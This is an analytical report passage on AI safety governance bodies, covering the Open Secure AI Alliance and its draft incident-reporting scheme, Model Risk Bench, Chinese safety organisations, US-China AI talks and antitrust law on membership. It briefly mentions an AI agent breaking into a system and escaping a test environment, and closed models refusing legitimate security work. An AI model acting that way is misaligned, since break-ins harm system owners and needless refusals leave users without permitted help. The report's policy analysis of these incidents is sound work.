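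SAFE overlaps only partly with the Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel. In its issue brief, the Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is ongoing and anticipates future risks, from incident reporting, which follows a defined event. It warns that confusing the two could produce badly designed systems and discourage companies from sharing. SAFE is mainly for incident reporting, and its members would have a duty to report, whereas the Forum's agreement only permits members to share. Microsoft could therefore send a newly discovered jailbreak to the Forum and an account of a break-in by an agent to SAFE without much duplication.

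The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still described SAFE as a request for comments when the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September. No incident is publicly known to have gone through SAFE. The alliance has its own members, a host to continue its work, and some functions in common with the Forum, but it will have made rules of its own only if its members adopt SAFE or something similar. Bluewin reported at the launch that partners took on no legally binding obligations when they joined.

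### Model Risk Bench and the members' tools

Nvidia launched the Model Risk Bench tools on 1 December at a conference in Washington, and they are available on the code-sharing site GitHub. The contributors include Nvidia, Microsoft, Cisco, Hugging Face, Reflection, Scale AI, Inflection AI and Hirundo, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

A developer starts with the Enterprise Model Risk Management Taxonomy, a shared list of risks written by Nvidia and Microsoft, and tests its model for those risks. If it finds a weakness, it can use targeted post-training, which means further training of a finished model to change particular behaviour. It then repeats the tests to check whether the change worked. The shared definitions should help buyers compare models from different developers, since two companies that both claim to have tested for "cyber misuse" may have tested for different things.

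Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has built the list of risks into a public index of model safety that covers open-weight and closed models. Its tests include legitimate requests as well as harmful ones. Without the legitimate requests, a model that refused everything would have a perfect record despite being useless. Closed models had failed in roughly this way in the Hugging Face incident, when they blocked legitimate security work.

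Model Risk Bench cannot make a published model safe regardless of who uses it. Post-training helps a company that wants a well-behaved model, but it does little to stop an attacker who downloads the model and removes its safeguards. The Forum's work on biological risk focuses more on this attacker, so the two bodies can both publish "safety evaluations" yet leave different dangers untested.

The alliance's members have also contributed many tools. Microsoft offers PyRIT, which automates red-teaming, and Amazon offers Cedar, a language for specifying what an agent may do. Uber has published key parts of a system that monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on its own machines. These tools are useful, but members built many of them for their own purposes and could have published them without an alliance. The alliance's main contribution may be to make such tools easier to find and combine.

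Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, called the open-source approach "a little bit fraught" because it was hard to say how anyone would validate what members contributed, SiliconANGLE reports. A digital signature can show who published a tool and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether it works.

| Project | Status in the available reports |
|---|---|
| NOOA, Nvidia's framework for testing and auditing agents | Available since July 2026 |
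| Members' own tools, such as PyRIT and Cedar | Available |
| Model Risk Bench | Available since December 2026 |
| SAFE | Draft, open for comment since August 2026 |
| Common standards for secure test environments | Aim announced at the launch |
| Published weights for SpaceXAI's Grok models | SpaceXAI's stated plan |

### Outsiders, open models and chip sales

The alliance's membership only partly fits the description of a club for developers outside the Forum. Nvidia, SpaceXAI, Mistral and Cohere belong to the alliance but not the Forum, and four of the Forum's six members do not belong to the alliance. The other two, Microsoft and Amazon, do belong, and Microsoft was a partner from the first day. Both already had access to the Forum's channel, so they did not need a substitute for it. Many of the alliance's members would also have been unlikely candidates for the Forum. Visa and DoorDash,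 for example, have no need to join an association of frontier developers, so their absence from the Forum is little evidence of their motives.

The missing laboratories have also agreed to work with Nvidia on security. The alliance builds partly on Akrites, a project for finding, fixing and disclosing flaws in important open-source software. When the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, it named Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants alongside Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Since these companies can evidently cooperate on ordinary software, disagreement over open-weight models seems a better explanation for the new division than exclusion from the Forum.

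The timing supports this. In July 2026 the Trump administration was debating how to respond to increasingly capable Chinese open-weight models, and the technology industry feared restrictions. On 24 July, three days before Nvidia's launch, companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft organised it and 235 companies signed. Tech.eu says the letter led to the alliance.

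Nvidia made the alliance's political aim explicit. In its founding statement, it asked policymakers to regard open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warned against blanket restrictions. Weatherford told Tech.eu that Nvidia wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" in the White House and Congress about new laws. These statements are strong evidence because Nvidia presents the alliance as a security project, so it has little reason to exaggerate its political motives.

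The speed of the launch is also consistent with this. Thirty-seven organisations could hardly have negotiated demanding safety commitments in the six days after OpenAI's disclosure, but they could quickly agree on a statement of principle, especially if many had just signed a similar letter. SAFE appeared only afterwards.

However, a wish to defend open models does not fully explain who joined. Google, OpenAI and Meta signed the letter but stayed out of the alliance, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) and Tech.eu. They may have objected to Nvidia's leadership or to particular projects, or they may have had no objection. A lobbying campaign would not need Model Risk Bench, either. GitLab says in *Building AI security in the open* (2026) that it joined to share its work on securing agents and learn from others, and that it wants customers to be able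 to choose between open and closed models. This public announcement may be selective, but the choice of models matters to GitLab's business whatever happens in Congress.

The central disagreement is whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Nvidia argues that defenders benefit when many people can inspect a model, find its weaknesses and adapt it to protect their own systems. Amodei accepts that open weights can widen access and strengthen competition, but doubts that defenders will necessarily gain more. His main example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon while vaccines and other defences took years. He proposes mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, rather than a ban on open-weight models as a category.

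Nvidia's best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where defenders can sometimes fix a flaw within days, so its argument is stronger for a model that finds software bugs than for one that could help design a pathogen. Even if the alliance's security tools succeeded completely, that would not settle whether developers should publish the weights of models with dangerous biological abilities. Amodei also has not shown that attackers will usually win. He treats this as a question for rigorous testing before release, and the alliance could accept such testing and still support open models.

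Nvidia also has a commercial reason to found an alliance like this. It sells chips to companies that train and run models of every kind, so it benefits when more organisations can run their own. Some of the other members' contributions make its products more useful. Cisco's DefenseClaw adds security controls to Nvidia's OpenShell agent software, and Okta is developing ways for agents inside OpenShell to connect securely to business applications. CrowdStrike is adapting one of Nvidia's Nemotron models for cyber defence. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, which helped draft SAFE and whose experience in July is the alliance's best argument for open models.

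Nvidia's decision to hand the alliance to the Linux Foundation is some evidence that it did not plan to control it. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed an industry consortium, and thought the move would make others more willing to contribute. But Nvidia can still profit without running the alliance. If free security tools persuade more companies to trust AI agents, those companies will need more computing power, and Nvidia will probably sell them some of it. Competing chip makers could also benefit, which gives members such as Intel a similar reason to help.

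The absent laboratories have commercial interests too. Bluewin points out that restrictions on open models could strengthen OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which profit from exclusive access to their closed models. That interest is a weak explanation for why OpenAI and Google are absent, since both signed a letter opposing such restrictions, and it does not explain Meta's absence. Amodei denies that Anthropic's position is meant to protect its business.

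Nvidia has both political and commercial reasons to oppose restrictions on open models, which would leave fewer organisations buying chips to run them. Nvidia most likely founded the alliance to protect the market for open models, using a real security failure as its best example, and its partners probably joined for a mixture of reasons. The safety work can still be genuine, and Model Risk Bench is useful even if Nvidia profits from it. SAFE is a harder test of the members' commitment because it would require them to disclose their own failures. A company that joined only to defend open models would lose nothing if SAFE remained a draft.

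## Bodies formed by and for Chinese AI developers

No Chinese developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, including Zhipu, whose open-weight model GLM 5.2 Hugging Face used to investigate the July break-in. China's three most prominent safety organisations are an industry alliance dating from 2017, an association of research institutes launched in 2025 and an intergovernmental organisation whose founders signed its agreement in 2026. The Chinese government helped to create or backed all three, and only the industry alliance has companies as members.

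### Established bodies without Chinese members

The Forum's six members are all American companies, and there is no record of a Chinese developer applying to join.

Governments have a separate network for the science of testing AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members started it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The signatories of the Paris call plan to build on this network. Its members are governments and their institutes,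 so no company can join, whether Chinese or American.

China's absence from the network could at first be explained by its lack of a national safety institute. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* describes China's part in the institutes' meetings and joint tests as uncertain while the network took shape. In February 2025, China presented an equivalent institute, so the lack of one no longer explained its absence. It was still not in the network in 2026, and there is no record of an application or a refusal.

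American export controls explain only a little of this. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, on the Entity List, the same list that interrupted Huawei's work with wireless bodies in 2019. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* explains that a listing bars trade and technology transfer but not non-commercial contact. The boundary is unclear for technical work, and the listing is likely to discourage people from testing it. An American laboratory could probably discuss a published safety test with BAAI, but sending it unpublished jailbreaks would be riskier. BAAI's listing does not explain why DeepSeek or Alibaba is outside the Forum.

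The Forum's requirement that members publish a safety framework may be a bigger obstacle. Developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge from the 2024 Seoul summit, promised to produce similar documents, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Three Chinese companies signed, but AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that none had fulfilled the commitments. A company without such a document would be ineligible for membership by its own choice.

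Nobody excluded Chinese companies from the Seoul pledge, which also provides the best evidence of how they respond to invitations. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the pledge's creators approached Chinese companies before the summit. Only Zhipu signed there. MiniMax and 01.AI signed around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. According to Geopolitechs, the organisers added them to the website two days before that summit without an announcement. Singer cautions that the other companies were not necessarily uninterested. He thinks an idea about governance lasts in China only if people can trace it to Chinese roots, so the companies may have wanted a Chinese version first.

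### The AI Industry Alliance and its safety commitments

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is the nearest Chinese equivalent of the Forum and predates it by almost six years. A group led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, set it up in October 2017, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET. Its members include leading technology companies and universities, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides it. Its secretary-general, Yu Xiaohui, also heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under that ministry. CSET adds that Chinese industry alliances help the Communist Party to place officials and committees inside private companies.

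In December 2024, CAICT announced the AIIA's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) also lists Baidu and Huawei as signatories. The signatories promised to set up teams to manage risk, test their models rigorously, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and carry out safety research.

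Singer thinks the drafters took their inspiration directly from the Seoul pledge, because the two texts are very similar and share some identical language. The Chinese commitments have more detail on data and infrastructure security. They also include safeguards for open-source releases, which suits an industry that publishes many of its best models. The Seoul pledge focuses more on red lines, which require a developer to decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them. A company could probably keep the Chinese commitments without setting any red lines. Singer suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive when the government wanted AI to help the economy grow.

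The commitments are voluntary, and the AIIA has no known power to punish companies that break them. But Chinese companies have reason to take ministry-backed commitments seriously. AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that, according to Singer, became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

In July 2025 CAICT and several other research institutions released an expanded version, which adds a commitment to international cooperation and covers the misuse of frontier systems in more detail. AI Frontiers calls this a second round and notes that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. Its absence is weak evidence that it had changed its mind, because research institutions launched the new text and CAICT planned to carry it out with companies that had already signed. GMT8 Press reports that, according to Yu, more than ten leading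 companies made commitments and disclosed information. Seventeen companies signed the original text, so this count could leave several unaccounted for, and a company's own disclosure is weaker evidence than an outside audit.

Companies took the initiative more clearly in forming a committee on AI security governance. Gao's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* credits Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and other AI companies with initiating it. The committee began with 58 organisations, including the National Internet Emergency Response Center and BAAI. It belongs to an existing association, so even here the companies did not found a separate body.

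### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) names eight founding institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
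- BAAI, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which also sits under the industry ministry.

No AI company is on the list. The most detailed account of the association is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. The paper concluded that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. Some of its members tested models, but the association itself did not, and it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and has employed over 100 people.

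The government has a role in the association, but its extent is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and the association's main public advocate, wrote that it had government support, and AI Frontiers reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission has confirmed this. Neither source establishes which department, if any, supervises it. Domestic rivalry may explain why the association is a network of existing institutions. In 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's safety institute, and a network meant the government did not have to choose one.

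In July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. All four countries belong to the network, which does not include China. Participants discussed how countries might recognise one another's safety standards. CnAISDA can propose such standards, but it has no known power to make developers follow them.

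### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Fudan University. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that is meant to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

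SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards, bringing the total to 37. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Caixin Global (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. WAICO is outside the United Nations system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

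In August WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, so its powers were unclear. Developers cannot join because its members are governments, but it could affect them by adopting standards that member states then write into law. At this early stage it seems to emphasise spreading AI as much as controlling it. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) mentions an offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries alongside the launch. Of the three Chinese bodies, WAICO overlaps least with the Forum.

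### A Chinese risk framework and the Forum's practice

At the 2025 conference, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The Forum requires its members to publish frameworks of this kind, but it leaves each member to write its own and publishes shared guidance. Comparing the two sides' joint documents therefore gives little evidence of how any one company behaves.

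| | Shanghai framework | Forum's published practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, and loss of control, including deception and self-replication | Chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks |
| Thresholds | A yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk | A core threshold for biological capabilities; members write their own frameworks |
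| Responses | Monitoring below the yellow line, stronger safeguards and controlled release above it, and suspension of development or release above the red line | Further assessment or stronger safeguards may follow at the biological threshold; members must show that a review can delay or suspend a release |

Under the Shanghai framework, if a model crosses the yellow line for help with biological weapons but not the red line, its developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use it. A Forum member with the same result would consult its own framework, which might require more or less.

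The Shanghai framework is therefore more specific than the Forum's common rules, but not necessarily stricter in practice. Lenient tests would make even a clear red line easy to satisfy, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest warn that the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes hard to judge. The framework also does not bind companies that have not adopted it, including DeepSeek.

The two organisations used it to test Chinese and foreign models. They found that none had crossed a red line, but that most were above the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory used Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's safety institute, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw the laboratory's work as converging with American and British evaluations in the risks it covered and its methods. Chinese researchers evidently adopted some of the same practices without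 belonging to the Forum or the government network.

### Whether exclusion caused the Chinese bodies

Exclusion from the established bodies would explain the Chinese ones only if they appeared afterwards and tried to replace something that Chinese developers were missing. The AIIA existed before the Forum, and New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019) shows that it was already drafting promises on AI safety and ethics in May 2019. Its 2024 commitments came after the Forum's founding, but they followed an invitation to sign the Seoul pledge. CnAISDA began a month before the United States listed BAAI, so that listing cannot have prompted it.

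The Chinese bodies also replace little of what the Forum offers. None of the three is known to run a confidential channel for warnings. If the developers had felt the lack of one, they would probably have built it early.

Domestic regulation explains the AIIA's commitments better. Rules from July 2023 require developers of public chatbots and image generators to register with the government. AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review* counts 238 registrations in 2024, out of 302 since the rules appeared, and likens the process to licensing. Registration tests mainly for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A company subject to these rules can use a voluntary pledge to show regulators that it is careful, and perhaps to influence future rules. The government was also expanding its work on standards. In September 2024, a national standards committee published an AI safety framework,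 reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). In December, the month of the AIIA's commitments, the industry ministry announced its first technical committee on AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024).

Regulation explains CnAISDA far less well. In mid-2025 its website was only in English, which would be strange for an organisation that wanted to guide Chinese developers. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses them. Singer, Elmgren and Guest think that the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions, but that several of its leaders are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, had warned for some time that AI could eliminate humanity.

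Exclusion from the established network of safety institutes may have played a small part in the association's founding. Chinese experts saw other countries create institutes and bring them together, and China needed a comparable institution to have any prospect of joining them. But that would be a reason to seek entry to the network, while founders of a rival normally want to do without it. The association's founding document supports the view that it was meant to help China join, since it calls for cooperation among safety institutes around the world, with the United Nations at the centre.

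Exclusion is a more plausible explanation for WAICO's founding. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* connects the founding with tighter American controls on advanced chips and model weights, which China portrays as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony. Several founders, such as Indonesia and Brazil, are also outside the ten-member government network. However, export controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy, and joining WAICO does not get them any chips. The controls could still have made an organisation led by China more attractive to other governments that feared similar treatment.

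China had diplomatic ambitions in AI before the latest export controls, and it pursued them even when other countries included it. It announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before attending Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park, to which it had been invited. WAICO looks like a continuation of that policy, and China might well have created something similar without the latest controls. As with SparkLink, American restrictions probably strengthened an effort that had other causes.

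I therefore attribute the AIIA's commitments mostly to domestic regulation and the example of Seoul, and the other two bodies mostly to diplomacy. A record of the Forum turning away a Chinese applicant would not change the order of events for the AIIA. Minutes showing that the government network refused CnAISDA would matter more, because they could explain why China put its effort into WAICO.

### Channels between China and the established bodies

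Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed the same pledge as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and scientists from both sides have written joint statements on catastrophic risk. The United States and China were also among 86 countries that endorsed a declaration on secure and trustworthy AI in New Delhi in February 2026, though Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

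A more practical channel came out of trade negotiations. In September 2026 the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it. On 26 September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two governments had agreed during Xi Jinping's state visit to continue the talks and establish a channel for reporting AI incidents. They did not agree on a name; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government on an "AI Dialogue".

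In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. This would be close to the Forum's work, but done by governments. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* places the next talks in Shenzhen, and UDN gives the date as 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that round as due later in the month. The commitments made before that round were to keep talking and set up the channel. Neither government is publicly known to have sent a warning through the channel.

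Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a US-China channel would first require each government to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, such as an AI agent breaking into a system in either country. Triolo also thought the channel would need technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutions.

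The Forum's voluntary information-sharing agreement could not replace compulsory reporting. CnAISDA would be a natural contact on the Chinese side, but it would need permanent staff and a clearer relationship with the government. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Even so, a narrow channel for incidents could be useful to developers that will never belong to the same association, provided they tell their own governments when something goes wrong.

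## Membership rules and the legal limits on refusing a rival

A private association can usually choose its members. Competition law restricts that freedom when the members are competitors and the firm they turn away needs something it can't easily get elsewhere. A developer refused by an AI safety body might therefore be able to sue, whether or not it also founded its own body. Its chances would depend on the safety body's power over customers and on how that body made its decision. The existing bodies have published little about how they make decisions.

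### The parts of a membership rule

An eligibility test can be generous or harsh depending on who applies it. Independent staff might accept a safety record that an applicant's competitors would call inadequate. Fees can keep out small firms, and some associations give more influence to members that pay more, as the Open Software Foundation did when it reserved most of its board for sponsors. Voting rights determine who can change the other rules later. Members take on duties, such as reporting incidents, and a body needs a way to remove members that neglect these duties. If expelled members have no right of appeal, a firm that often criticises the others may worry about losing its place.

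The table below compares four bodies on these points. The last is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the Chinese association most similar to the Frontier Model Forum. "Not published" means the body's public membership pages omit the item. For the AIIA, "not known" is a safer label because it may have a charter that foreign accounts have not described.

| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA (planned) | Open Secure AI Alliance | AIIA |
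|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Frontier capability, a safety record and a commitment to contribute | Undecided | Industry, researchers and government partners, subject to vetting | Not known; members include technology companies and universities |
| Who decides | Not published; a board of members' representatives oversees the Forum | Not announced | The Linux Foundation | Not known; a ministry guides the association |
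| Fees and tiers | Members pay fees; amounts not published | Not announced | Not published | Not known |
| Votes | One class of voting members; voting rules not published | Not announced | Not published | Not known |
| Duties | Take part in activities and help fund them for at least three years | Undecided; planned rules cover testing and incident reports | No binding duties at launch; SAFE would add reporting deadlines | Safety commitments are voluntary |
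| Expulsion and appeal | Not published | Not announced | Not published | Not known |

The gaps in SAFA's membership rules are unsurprising, since it has not launched. The Forum has less excuse for its own gaps, because it admitted two companies in 2024 and must have had some way of deciding.

The Forum "has one class of voting members", according to its 2024 tax return as reported by Siviq, an online database of non-profit organisations. Unlike the Open Software Foundation, it therefore doesn't appear to rank its voting members, though they could still pay different fees. The return also lists expenses of $1,026,420, about half of the Forum's revenue that year. The Forum could therefore have admitted a small developer at a reduced fee and still covered its costs, although a young organisation has good reason to build up reserves.

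Outsiders can advise an industry body without having a vote in it. One version of the Frontier Model Forum's mission page describes a planned advisory board of leaders from across the AI field. Advisers could warn the members that a rule would unfairly affect open-weight developers, but the members could ignore the warning.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts the Open Secure AI Alliance, runs other projects whose rules suggest what the alliance might adopt. Companies must join the Linux Foundation before they can join its Confidential Computing Consortium, which works on protecting data while computers process it. *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) lets anyone take part in that foundation's technical projects, whether or not they are members, while a governing board guides the organisation and its fundraising supports the projects. If the alliance copied this arrangement,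 a developer refused membership could still contribute to the tools.

### Confidential data and wide adoption

A safety body's need for members it can trust with secrets conflicts with the aim of recruiting as many members as possible so that everybody follows its standards. Suppose each member has a 2% chance per year of leaking the warnings it receives, and that leaks are independent. With six members, as at the Forum, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. With 120 members, roughly the size of the Open Secure AI Alliance in August 2026, it is 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or about 91%. To reduce that to 11%, the host would need members that were each about twenty times less likely to leak.

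An incident exchange limited to model developers would often lack the evidence needed to explain a failure. An AI agent may run on one company's model, another's cloud service and a third's software, and a flaw in any of them could let it out of its test environment. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that SAFE, the alliance's proposed incident exchange, would accept model developers, cloud and hosting providers, business customers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure and government organisations.

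SAFE's drafters want to combine this wide membership with confidential reports, which is possible only if most members never see the raw material. A small group of reviewers could read each report, warn the affected organisations, and later publish a test or a software setting that prevents the same failure. The Linux Foundation's summary of the draft is compatible with this. But the reviewers would then have the same power as the members of a small club, and a developer might care more about who chose the reviewers than about whether it could join SAFE.

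The Linux Foundation already hosts both open and restricted bodies. OpenSSF's technical projects are open to everyone. Akrites, which fixes flaws in open-source software, prioritises confidentiality and invites organisations that contribute engineers or money, according to the Linux Foundation. The difference makes sense because finished security tools are safe to share widely, unlike details of unfixed flaws. A body that does both kinds of work should therefore probably have separate entry rules for each. The Forum could, for example, let any developer help write its testing guidance but restrict access to its channel for jailbreaks.

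### How other standards bodies choose their rules

Standards organisations also have to decide how much to ask of the companies they want to attract. *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2007) studied the procedures of about 60 such organisations. It measured how far each favoured technology owners over technology users, and recorded what each required of owners whose inventions became part of a standard, such as disclosing relevant patents, or licensing them free of charge or on reasonable terms.

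The study tested Lerner and Tirole's theory of forum shopping, in which the owner of an invention chooses which organisation will endorse it. In the theory, users find an endorsement more convincing from an organisation that puts their interests first. The owner of an excellent invention needs little help to persuade users, so the owner can choose a friendly organisation and make few concessions. The owner of a mediocre invention has to seek endorsement from a tougher organisation and offer users better terms.

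In line with the theory, organisations that leaned towards owners demanded fewer concessions from them, and better standards tended to come from those organisations. The link between leanings and demands was weaker where owners had few organisations to choose from. Organisations that insisted on free licences were also less likely to require companies to disclose their patents, presumably because a patent matters less to users who will never have to pay for it.

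The study suggests that an AI body's entry conditions partly reflect which companies can do without it. A laboratory with a popular model could decline to join a demanding body without losing many customers, while a newcomer might accept strict conditions to earn customers' trust. The result on free licences suggests that a body can replace one demand with another. For instance, a safety body that tested every model itself might not need applicants to publish such detailed accounts of their own tests.

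However, these are correlations, and they concern patents rather than admission. A user can read a licence and see whether an owner has kept its promise, but cannot easily tell whether a laboratory has tested its models carefully. A safety body that required little of strong developers would therefore take a greater risk than a standards organisation that let the owner of a good invention charge for it.

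### The alliance's queue of applicants

The Open Secure AI Alliance describes itself as open to "industry, researchers, and government partners", and anyone can read and comment on its draft proposals. But when the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, the foundation began vetting companies that wanted to join. Mark Weatherford of Nvidia told a conference in Prague in October that "hundreds and hundreds" of companies were in the queue, Tech.eu reports. He added that there were some companies and organisations "that you may not want to be part of this".

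A body like this has to turn some applicants away. A criminal group could register a company, join, and learn which attacks defenders had not yet noticed. A firm might also join only to use the alliance's name in its marketing. American sanctions may require the foundation to reject certain applicants. In October 2024, for example, developers of the Linux kernel removed about a dozen people with Russian connections from its list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements, though anyone could still download the code.

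None of this shows that the foundation vets applicants fairly. The alliance's website gives no criteria, timetable or right of appeal, so a rejected company could not easily tell whether the foundation had found a security risk or a member had objected to a competitor. Weatherford, who works for Nvidia rather than the foundation, did not say that any applicant had been refused. New members, such as GitLab, are still joining. A long queue could result from careful checks, too few staff or quiet favouritism. The foundation could help outsiders tell these causes apart by publishing its criteria and the number of applications it has accepted, refused and not yet examined.

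Delay can also have the effect of a refusal. A two-week wait does little harm, but a company that waits a year while members adopt SAFE's rules misses the decisions it wanted to influence. A complaint about delay would be weaker if the alliance continued to let non-members comment on its drafts.

### American law on refusing a competitor

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts hold a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, illegal *per se*, which means without examining their effects. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Five Supreme Court cases show how judges came to treat associations that turn competitors away.

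The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared news and forbade members to sell it to anyone else. Its board could freely admit a newspaper that did not compete with a member. If a competing member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the membership and had to make a large payment, more than $400,000 for a morning paper in Chicago. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that these by-laws violated the Sherman Act. AP pointed out that newspapers could buy news from other agencies, but the Court thought an association's restrictions could be unlawful even if it did not control the whole market. Under the remedy, AP could still choose its members, but it could not count competition with a member against an applicant.

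*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) concerned the seal of approval that the American Gas Association gave to gas appliances that passed its tests. Radiant Burners complained that the association had twice refused to approve the company's ceramic burner. According to the complaint, the tests were not objective, makers of competing burners influenced them, and the association's member gas companies would not supply gas for unapproved burners. Lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it, treating the alleged joint refusal to supply gas as illegal per se. The Court had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so it made no finding that the tests were biased.

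Two years later, in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court held the exchange liable for acting against a nonmember without a fair procedure. The exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer. It gave him no notice or hearing and would not explain why. The exchange's duty under federal law to regulate its members might have justified some action of this kind, but the Court found that nothing in that duty could justify the lack of a fair procedure.

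Some lower courts then concluded that any association that expelled a competitor without a hearing had broken the law. The Court rejected this in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). Northwest, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers, had expelled Pacific without a hearing after Pacific failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative but no longer shared in its profits. The Court held that an expulsion is illegal per se only if the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. Otherwise a judge must apply the rule of reason, and the lack of a hearing does not settle the case. The Court also largely limited *Silver* to its setting, in which a statute had authorised self-regulation.

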